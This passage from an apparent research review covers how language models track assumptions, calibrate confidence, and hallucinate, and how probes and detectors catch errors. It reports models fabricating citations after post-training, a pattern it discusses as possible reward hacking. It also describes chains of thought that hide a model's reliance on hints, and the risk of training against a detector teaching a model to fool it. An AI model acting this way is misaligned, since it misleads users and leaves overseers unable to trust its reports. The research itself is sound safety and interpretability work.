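An experimenter could look for a representation of whether a claim is assumed or asserted by comparing activations after "Suppose R is allergic to penicillin" with activations after "R is allergic to penicillin", followed by identical text. Swapping only the difference in activations between the two runs would test whether the model uses it. If it does, the swap should turn "R should avoid amoxicillin" into "If R is allergic, she should avoid amoxicillin", and vice versa, without changing which drugs the model classifies as penicillins.

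### Why models drop an assumption

In most of the failures above, the model probably did represent the assumption. DeepSeek-R1's output included doubts about the incomplete problems. Mistral 7B's output explicitly denied the premise that Li Wei lives in Russia, so the model had represented it. The models that failed to acknowledge a user's false belief had often just checked whether that belief was true.

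A model could also lose an assumption over a long text, just as binding weakens when filler separates the items in a list. There is little evidence on this, because most of the prompts were a few sentences long and Nguyen and Salim tested single exchanges. An experimenter could keep the assumption and the final question fixed, vary the amount of neutral text between them, and repeat the assumption just before the question in half the runs. If errors increase with distance and the repetition removes them, the model had lost the assumption or could no longer retrieve it. If the errors remain despite the repetition, something else is overriding the assumption.

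When a model detects missing information but guesses anyway, the more likely cause is training that rewards answering. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. On GSM8K problems, the model then wrote longer responses and recognised missing premises less often. So few examples probably changed its habits more than its abilities. They attribute the habit in reasoning models to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers in the right format without adequately limiting length. Their experiment shows that training on one model's responses can pass the habit to another, but not that reinforcement learning caused it in the first place.

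Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same mixture of complete and incomplete problems, and rewarding only one copy for pointing out that a premise is missing. They could then use a probe to check whether both copies still represent that a premise is missing. If both do, and only the rewarded copy stops guessing, the guessing comes from how the model was rewarded and not from a failure to represent the missing premise.

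## Confidence and overconfidence

A model that is guessing could tell its user so. If an assistant writes that it is 90% sure of a treatment for R, the doctor needs to know how often such answers are right. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. It is overconfident if its answers are right less often than it states.

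### Measuring calibration

Suppose an assistant answers 100 medical questions. It states a confidence of 90% for 60 of its answers, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It states 60% for the other 40, and 20 of those (50%) are right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each level:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.13

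The assistant's confidence is therefore off by 13 percentage points on average. Real models produce many different confidence values, so researchers first sort the answers into bins of similar confidence.

Confidence can have a low ECE and still not help anyone find the wrong answers. The assistant got 65 of the 100 answers right, so if it had stated 65% every time, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence wouldn't have helped the doctor decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this kind of case to distinguish calibration from discrimination, which means giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The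 assistant's AUROC is 0.63 in the example, and it would be 0.5 if the assistant always stated 65%.

### Where the confidence comes from

One possible measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the next token. If the model gives "amoxicillin" a probability of 0.8 as the next word of R's plan, it is estimating how the text will continue, and amoxicillin may still be the wrong drug. Another measure is stated confidence, such as "I'm 90% sure", which the model generates like any other text. A third is a correctness probe, which predicts from the model's activations whether its answer is right. The probes used to find truth directions are similar, but they classify statements given to the model rather than the model's own answers.

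*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) cites *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that token probabilities are well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Token probabilities suit these questions because each possible answer can be a single token. In free text, the model divides its probability among many ways of giving the same answer.

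### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues addressed the problem of wording in *Nature* in 2024 with a measure called semantic entropy. To compute it, the experimenter:

1. asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens
2. groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if a language model judges that each implies the other
3. estimates the probability of each group, for example from its share of the answers
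4. computes the entropy of these probabilities, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over more groups.

Suppose the question is which British city was the European City of Culture in 1990. The model gives ten answers, all in different words. Six name Glasgow, three name York and one names Liverpool. The semantic entropy is

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.30 bits

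If the experimenter had treated every wording as a separate answer, the entropy would have been log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. This entropy would have been the same if all ten answers had named Glasgow in different words, but the semantic entropy would have been zero.

But the semantic entropy would also be zero if all ten answers had wrongly named York instead of Glasgow. The measure only detects errors that vary from one sample to the next, so it misses an error that the model repeats every time, perhaps because it learned a common misconception from its training text.

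### Reasoning models and post-training

Stated confidence can be badly wrong in reasoning models. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, gave two of them, Qwen3-14B and a smaller Ministral model, four sets of factual questions. They compared each model's stated confidence with a linear probe on the activation between the chain of thought and the final answer. They had trained the probe only on questions from one of the sets, TriviaQA. The results for Qwen were:

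| Question set | Answers right | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe's low error on SimpleQA is impressive because most answers in its training data were right. A probe that always gave the TriviaQA average of 73% would have had an ECE of about 0.66 on SimpleQA, as bad as that of the model's stated confidence. The probe must have detected that far fewer of the model's answers were right on SimpleQA.

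Token probabilities were even more poorly calibrated than stated confidence, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.695 on the three datasets other than TriviaQA. A chain of thought usually determines the answer before the model writes it on the final line, so that line may have a high probability even if the reasoning was unsound.

The error in models' stated confidence also varies between question sets. Xi and colleagues used TriviaQA to learn what accuracy corresponded to each level of stated confidence. Converting the stated confidences this way reduced the ECE on TriviaQA to 0.013, but on the other three sets it was still 0.274.

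Training probably contributes to overconfidence. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, which typically rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes the resulting models as systematically overconfident. They tend to state the same few confidence values whether their answers are right or wrong.

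Post-training on instructions and human feedback seems to have a similar effect, according to earlier research described in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026). In the paper's own experiments, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on four question sets was 45% to 52% before post-training and about 88% after. The size of this increase is uncertain, because the same base model averaged only 19% to 24% on three of those sets in another of the paper's experiments. Higher confidence also isn't overconfidence if accuracy rises with it.

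Post-trained models are not always badly calibrated. Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.12 when Kumaran and colleagues tested it, mainly on trivia questions and without written reasoning. Qwen's results show that the error can be several times larger on harder questions.

### How a model arrives at the number

Kumaran and colleagues also traced how Gemma produces its stated confidence. Their prompt contained a question, Gemma's answer, and then a request to rate the answer. Gemma might evaluate the answer only when it reaches the request, or it might evaluate the answer immediately and retrieve the result later, much as source reports draw on a trace in the cache.

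The evidence favours retrieval. Steering the activation at the line break just after the answer changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the next token had no effect. The line break comes before the request for a rating, so the activation there could not depend on that request. The researchers also copied the activation at the line break from a low-confidence run into a high-confidence one. This lowered Gemma's stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same.

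With a shorter prompt, the researchers stopped the last token before the rating from attending to the line break, and the rating changed in up to 21% of trials. When they instead stopped it from attending to the question and answer, the rating changed in about 10% of trials, no more than in a control test. Even 21% is a modest share, so Gemma probably has other routes to the rating.

The activation at the line break in a later layer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the token probabilities together explained 10%, so the stored evaluation isn't a copy of those probabilities.

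Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how ready it is to stand by its answer. Eight models, including GPT-4o and several reasoning models, answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model decided whether to show its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Across all conditions, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

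This difference proves little on its own. If a model withheld every answer below a set confidence level, its confidence would predict the decision perfectly, no matter how well it tracked correctness. Kumaran therefore took the four models that answered without written reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that their token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

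The test relies on the assumption that token probabilities capture most of a model's evidence for its answer. This assumption is reasonable for these four models, because their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence did. It is less reasonable for the reasoning models, because stated confidence was the better indicator of correctness in four of seven comparisons.

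The activations of Gemma 4 31B support the same interpretation. Just after the answer, one probe predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Steering along a direction for stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

### What a correctness probe detects

A correctness probe may have a similar problem, because a model usually judges its right answers to be right. A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones could therefore have learned to detect the model's own judgement. In July 2026, Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this with cases where the two disagree:

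| | Model judges its answer right | Model judges its answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

For example, a model that calculates 14 × 14 as 197 and then confirms this answer belongs in C. A direction for correctness should rank B above C, and a direction for the model's judgement should do the reverse.

Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using questions about mathematics and film actors. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer to each question, asked the model whether each was correct, and excluded the answers on which its judgement was weak. For each subject, Lu took the mean difference in activations between right and wrong answers as a direction and tested it on the other subject. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model judged correct above right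 answers that it judged wrong, with scores between 0.57 and 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. The direction therefore followed the model's judgement, although Lu had used only correctness labels to find it.

Lu then tried to separate the two influences, writing A to D for the mean activation of each group:

correctness = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

judgement = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

The judgement direction carried over to the other subject in all eight tests, with scores from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction did worse than chance at ranking B above C, with scores from 0.17 to 0.44. One reason may be that Lu treated judgement as yes or no. If a model's confidence is higher for its right answers than for the wrong ones it endorses, A − C still contains some of its judgement, and the direction will tend to score C above B.

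These results are compatible with Xi and colleagues' finding that a probe can be well calibrated. Their probe mainly detects the difference between questions a model can answer and questions it can't. Lu's test removes most of that difference, because every question had produced both right and wrong answers. Among several answers to the same question, the AUROC of Xi and colleagues' probe was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. When they used it to pick the best answer, it did about as well as a majority vote.

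### Consistent answers that give way

People also take a model to be confident when it gives the same answer every time. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) started with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. For example, when asked who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the model named Marcelo Viana in every sample, but it switched to Jacob Palis when the prompt showed other AI agents agreeing on Palis. Misleading context reduced accuracy on the 995 questions from 100% to 33.8%.

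Xu and colleagues proposed a score that also takes account of related questions, such as others about Viana's career:

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is the share of samples in which the model answers the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for m related questions. If a model always answers the question about the vice-presidency correctly, and answers three related questions correctly 100%, 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 0.71.

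In the main experiments, the researchers used 2,000 facts with about eight related questions each. They took the facts that a model had always answered correctly and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. When other agents in the prompt misled the model, accuracy fell by 11% to 19% on the high-scoring facts and by 23% to 29% on the low-scoring ones, depending on the model. These drops were much smaller than the one in the first test. Asking a model to reconsider its answer usually reduced the drops, but written reasoning sometimes made them larger.

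The score has limited use as a warning, because computing it requires knowing the right answers to all the related questions. Changing an answer is also not always a fault, since a model that defers to several apparently informed colleagues is responding to evidence, even if the evidence is bad.

### A missing signal or an unused one

Miao and Ungar argue that models have the information they need to state their confidence accurately but don't express it. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, they trained one probe to predict a model's accuracy on each question and another to predict its stated confidence. In the Qwen base model, the two probes' directions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. They then steered each model's stated confidence towards the accuracy probe's estimate on mathematics problems, which reduced Mistral's expected calibration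 error from 0.351 to 0.033.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly unrelated. Steering could have made the model state any number the researchers supplied, so its success doesn't show that the model could have used the accuracy signal on its own. The model also rated its confidence without solving the problem. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which concerns the chance of solving a question, from confidence afterwards, which concerns a particular answer.

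Xi and colleagues have better evidence, from a training experiment. Qwen had answered the question about the 1990 City of Culture with York and a confidence of 85%, while the probe gave this answer 66%. The researchers replaced the 85 with 66 throughout the response. They trained the base version of Qwen on 10,000 responses to TriviaQA questions that they had altered in this way, then tested it on the other three sets:

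| Confidence in the training responses | ECE on the other three sets |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.542 |
| Qwen's original numbers | 0.522 |
| Share of Qwen's sampled answers that were right | 0.227 |
| The probe's estimate | 0.113 |

The trained model could output confidence scores for new questions without a probe. Its AUROC also rose from 0.715 to 0.783, so training did more than lower its scores. On a third of the TriviaQA questions, the original model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 200%. Training reduced that share to 13%.

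The probe's estimates worked better as labels than the shares of right answers, even though the shares were more accurate. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to state what its activations already encode, but can only memorise the rest. If so, Qwen was overconfident about questions it couldn't answer largely because its stated confidence didn't reflect a signal in its activations. Kumaran's results suggest this may be because stated confidence expresses readiness to commit to an answer more than the evidence for it.

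For individual wrong answers, the signal itself seems to be weak or absent. Xi and colleagues also gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's confidence in that answer still averaged 0.67, and the other measures of confidence ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. Training the model to state the probe's estimate did not help with these errors. If R's plan contains such a mistake, the stated confidence, the semantic entropy and the probe may all look reassuring, and the doctor will find the mistake only by checking the plan against a source outside the model.

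## Hallucination

If a model names the wrong author of a paper, its claim is false. If it summarises R's letter and says that R had a rash, which the letter never mentions, the supplied text doesn't support its claim. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls agreement with the world "factuality" and agreement with the supplied text "source faithfulness". A claim can have one without the other. R may really have had a rash, which would make the summary true but unsupported. If the letter is wrong about the allergy, a summary that repeats the error is supported but false.

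Which model hallucinates less can depend on whether answers are judged by factuality or by faithfulness to the source. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, gave small models short texts with one false statement, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and then asked about that fact. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases. A Mamba model of the same size, trained on the same text but without attention, repeated it in 566. Mamba did better on factuality, but Pythia did better on source faithfulness, because the examples in the prompt instructed the models to answer only from the text.

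### Errors from error-free text

Some false statements come from false training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models would make errors even if every training statement were true. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

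Their argument links generating valid statements to recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. A test mixes statements from the training text, all valid, with equally many errors picked at random from E. To turn a language model into a classifier, we accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

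err ≥ 2 · err(classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err(classifier) is the share of test statements that the classifier gets wrong.

The classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Both kinds of mistake the classifier can make imply errors in the model's own output. If it accepts an error, the model generates that error more often than picking at random from the possible errors would. If it rejects valid statements, those statements make up some share of the training text, and the model gives about that much total probability to all the statements the classifier rejects. Each valid statement among them gets at most 1/|E|, so when errors far outnumber valid statements, most of that probability falls on errors.

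δ is the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a measure of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities the model assigns to whole texts, not the confidence it states. δ should be small after training on text prediction. If it were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, so training would not yet have reached a minimum of the loss.

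Birthdays show what this implies for facts that follow no pattern. Nothing about a person reveals the date, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these mentions are the only one for that person. Then s is 0.2, m is 364, and the two correction terms are about 0.005 and 0.015. If δ is zero, the model gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With only a million mentions and the same s, the guaranteed rate is about 8%.

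Alan Turing devised a method that uses the facts that occur only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If a fifth of the mentions in a sample are of people mentioned only once, then about a fifth of new mentions will be of people who are not in the sample. When a model is asked for the birthday of someone missing from its training text, it gives a date because it has learned from that text that questions about birthdays usually get one.

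The theorem assumes that the correct answers are random and independent of each other, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Many real facts break the first assumption. A model can use a person's name to guess her nationality more accurately than it can guess her birthday. The theorem also doesn't cover errors about information in the prompt. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

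The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor predictor of text, with a large δ. Training after the text-prediction stage can move a model toward this behavior.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage developers from making this change. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit.

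Suppose that model A answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer the other 35. Model A has the higher accuracy, although it made four times as many false claims. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks should state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect to score

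p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, each wrong answer subtracts three points, so A scores −60 and B scores 25.

The argument about scores is sound, but it is less clear how much hallucination it explains. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), guessing always helps on multiple-choice questions, but on open questions it helps only if the model has some information about the answer. A blind guess at a birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average, which is a weak incentive to invent dates.

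Benchmark scores influence training indirectly, when developers use them to choose between methods, rather than as the reward a model learns from. Human ratings influence it more directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer confident answers, and how the reward model trained on their ratings learns this preference. Some developers also train models to decline some questions. According to Google's technical report on Gemma 2, training examples that encouraged this improved the model's factuality scores.

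*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the incentive explanation on open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The 900 questions covered law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct citation. Across twelve versions of the models, fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect than asking for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

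Naboulsi expected post-training to increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, which would have supported the incentive explanation more specifically. He did not find this pattern, even after adding three more models. He concludes that rewards for well-sourced answers may cause fabrication, but that models following the instruction to cite sources could explain the same results. Settling the question would require training copies of one model with different rewards. The fabrication rates are also somewhat uncertain, because the model that checked citations on the web sometimes failed to find real works and counted them as fabricated.

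### A familiar name

A model can decline to answer at the right moments only if its internal representations distinguish facts it can recall correctly from those it can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features that partly make this distinction. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active on the names of known entities but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

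The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. In a sentence about a Beatles song, a "known" feature was active at "Yellow Submarine" and an "unknown" feature at "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" ones less often, as expected.

These features also affect whether the model answers. Amplifying the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Editing the model's weights so that it could no longer write to this feature's direction made it decline far less often. Amplifying the "known" feature made it invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also strong,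 at about twice the size of the activation itself.

The "unknown" feature interferes with recall as well as triggering an apology. In Gemma, certain attention heads retrieve facts from the activation at a name, and they attend to known names more than to unknown ones. Amplifying the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the name was well known.

Anthropic's researchers traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which they published in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. When a user asks this model anything, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to their activity. If the model recognises the name, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppress both groups, and the model answers. The researchers tested this account by changing the features:

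| Question | Normal response | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declines | Amplify "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Amplify "unknown name" | Still doesn't decline |
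| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Amplify "known answer" | Hallucinates |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | Suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declines |

The model credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous image recognition paper written by other people. It recognised his name but apparently could not recall any of his papers. Recognising the name was enough to weaken the default refusal, and once the model had started to answer, its associations with Karpathy led it to a plausible paper from his field. The model was less familiar with Batson, one of the researchers on the project, so it still refused.

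The interventions support this explanation well, since suppressing the recognition features restored the refusal in a naturally occurring hallucination. But it concerns one hallucination in one model. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than their normal activity, and amplifying "unknown name" for Jordan did not work as they expected. They conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

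### What detectors detect

A correctness probe can serve as a hallucination detector. It could flag an error before the model has finished writing, without the repeated sampling that semantic entropy needs. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a similar signal among the features of a 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma, using only questions that the model tried to answer. The best feature, read just before the answer began, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In news text, the same feature was active in sentences about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. Gemma may therefore use the same general representation of something being unknown when it is uncertain about its own answer.

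The researchers chose this feature because it worked on films, cities and songs, so its score doesn't show that it would work on a new task. Evidence on transfer is mixed. Xi and colleagues' probe stayed fairly well calibrated on new sets of factual questions. But Naboulsi describes a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which a probe trained on deliberately misleading answers failed to detect misleading answers that arose from ordinary training on human feedback.

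*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, October 2025) argues that such detectors track how a model arrives at an answer, not whether the answer is true. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", the answer is wrong, but it comes from a real, strong association between Obama and Chicago. The model would use the same process to recall a correct fact about him. If it completes the same sentence about the obscure Brenda Johnston with "Portland", it has no such association to draw on.

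To separate these cases, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete 12,293 factual statements. They then stopped later tokens from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the prediction changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, they called it an associated hallucination. They called the other wrong answers unassociated. The results for Llama were:

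| | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share for the least popular subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share for the most popular subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Detectors' AUROC against correct answers | – | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |

A detector's overall score can hide its weakness on associated hallucinations. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.6 for associated ones would score 0.85 on Llama's errors, 84% of which were unassociated. Among errors about the most popular subjects, about 29% were associated, so the same detector would score about 0.81 there. Users probably ask about popular subjects more often than those subjects appear in a random sample of facts.

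Some of the similarity between associated hallucinations and correct answers comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted them, since both groups depend on attention to the name. But damaging the activations at the name, or those at the last token, also affected the two groups in much the same way, which is better evidence that the model produces them by the same process. Another probe might still find a difference. Lu's finding that directions for correctness tend to follow the model's own judgement also supports Cheang and colleagues.

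Hallucinations about a supplied text may look different inside the model. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, used a version of the logit lens to follow how models with about a billion parameters or fewer interpret ambiguous words. In one example, "river" showed that "bank" meant a riverbank. The activations matched words about rivers in earlier layers but words about finance in later ones, and the model answered wrongly. A score for how well each layer fitted the context predicted such failures, though models this small may misread contexts that a larger model would handle easily.

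An observer who has the source text can also ask another model to check the answer. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), gpt-6-sol had a balanced accuracy of 82.7% at detecting answers with claims that conflicted with a supplied source or went beyond it. It missed 5.9% of the answers with such claims and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the others. Perplexity Decider, a cheaper model that only chooses between fixed verdicts, had the same balanced accuracy but missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. A clinic choosing between them would have to decide whether missed errors or false alarms were worse.

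### Training a model to decline

If a model's activations separate known facts from guesses, training should be able to teach it to decline to guess. Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse one type of hallucination while keeping their correct answers. The models learned to decline 82% of unassociated hallucinations but only 33% of associated ones. Xi and colleagues' training on a probe's estimates was similarly limited and did not help with wrong answers that Qwen gave every time.

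Neither experiment directly rewarded a model for a low reading on a hallucination detector. Such a reward could backfire if the model learned to change the activations the detector reads without becoming more accurate. Developers could check for this by testing the trained model with a second detector not used in training and by comparing the model's answers with the facts.

### How often models hallucinate

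A hallucination rate depends on which questions are included and what counts as a hallucination. In the earlier example, model A was wrong on 40% of all questions and 40% of those it attempted. Model B was wrong on 10% of all questions but 15% of those it attempted. A rate for source faithfulness would include true claims that the source doesn't support.

Naboulsi's 56.7% figure covers fabricated citations, including those whose details point to a different real work. Two-thirds of the questions asked for works that don't exist or that few people cite, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use. Earlier studies that he mentions found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, and that commercial legal research tools had hallucination rates of 17% to 33% despite searching a database of cases before answering. These studies used different questions and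 kinds of system, so their figures don't show a trend.

To test for factual errors, Sadi and colleagues asked the two 2.8-billion-parameter models 200 questions from SimpleQA. Each model answered three correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182 questions. The models had not been trained to decline to answer, and the questions concern obscure facts.

None of these rates describes the strongest assistants of 2026. Liu and colleagues' results for gpt-6-sol are more recent, but they measure how well it detects hallucinations in other models' text, not how often it hallucinates. It is also unclear whether better reasoning makes models less factual. Yu, Li and colleagues examined 58 sources, and none showed under matched conditions that a particular change improved reasoning but made factual errors more common.

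### What inspection could prevent

Better access to activations could prevent many hallucinations about unfamiliar subjects. If a doctor asks about an obscure drug trial and the model has no associations with its name, a detector has a good chance of picking this up, and the assistant could then decline to answer or search for the trial. The model still couldn't supply the missing fact. Sadi and colleagues took 111 answers that contained errors and asked the models separately about the first fact each answer got wrong. The models answered correctly only twice, so they could rarely have given the correct fact in the original answer.

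An assistant that paused at its first error might avoid some later ones, even if it couldn't correct the first. When the researchers replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and let the models continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing it with a different wrong fact worked about as well.

Hallucinations about familiar subjects are harder to catch. A model may recall a lot about penicillin but not the result of a particular study of it. Recognising the drug may suppress the refusal, as Karpathy's name did, and a detector may mistake the invented result for ordinary recall. Weakening the recognition features in general wouldn't solve this, because doing so also made Claude hesitate about Michael Jordan. Developers would need a signal for whether the model can recall the specific fact, and the evidence for such a signal is much weaker than the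 evidence that models recognise names.

Inspection is more promising when the right information is in the prompt. Feng and colleagues' propositional probes sometimes reflected a text more faithfully than the model's answer did. If a letter lists patient R's allergy as penicillin but the model's summary gives it as aspirin, a probe might show that the model had linked R to penicillin, and the assistant could correct the summary. If the letter itself is wrong, the probe would only reproduce the error.

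## Explicit records outside the network: written reasoning, logical translation and stored provenance

Developers can have a system keep a record outside the model's activations. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, translate a text into formulas for a separate program, or add claims to a store that keeps each one with its source. People can read all of these without a probe. But a record that accompanies R's treatment plan explains the plan only if the plan depends on that record. Otherwise, the record may mislead the doctor, because it looks like an explanation.

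### Chains of thought

Writing out steps can make a model more accurate even if the written steps do not fully describe how it reached its answer. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can compute before it outputs a token. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model use it in the next step, which probably helped DeepSeek-R1 count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

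A chain of thought is faithful if it acknowledges what influenced the answer. To test this, researchers ask a question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges this. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2023. They added biases to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers. The models' answers followed the biases, but their written reasoning never mentioned them.

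Young also describes a 2025 Anthropic study of two reasoning models. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning made a model use hints more often, the model acknowledged them in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time.

In his own experiment, Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own previous answer.

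These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure acknowledgement. Young's second method, which searched for key phrases and referred unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%, moving the model from seventh place to first. A phrase search counts any mention of the hint, even if the chain of thought then gives other reasons for the answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% in Young's test isn't evidence of progress since Anthropic's study, because Young's hints were more explicit and he may have tested a different version of the model.

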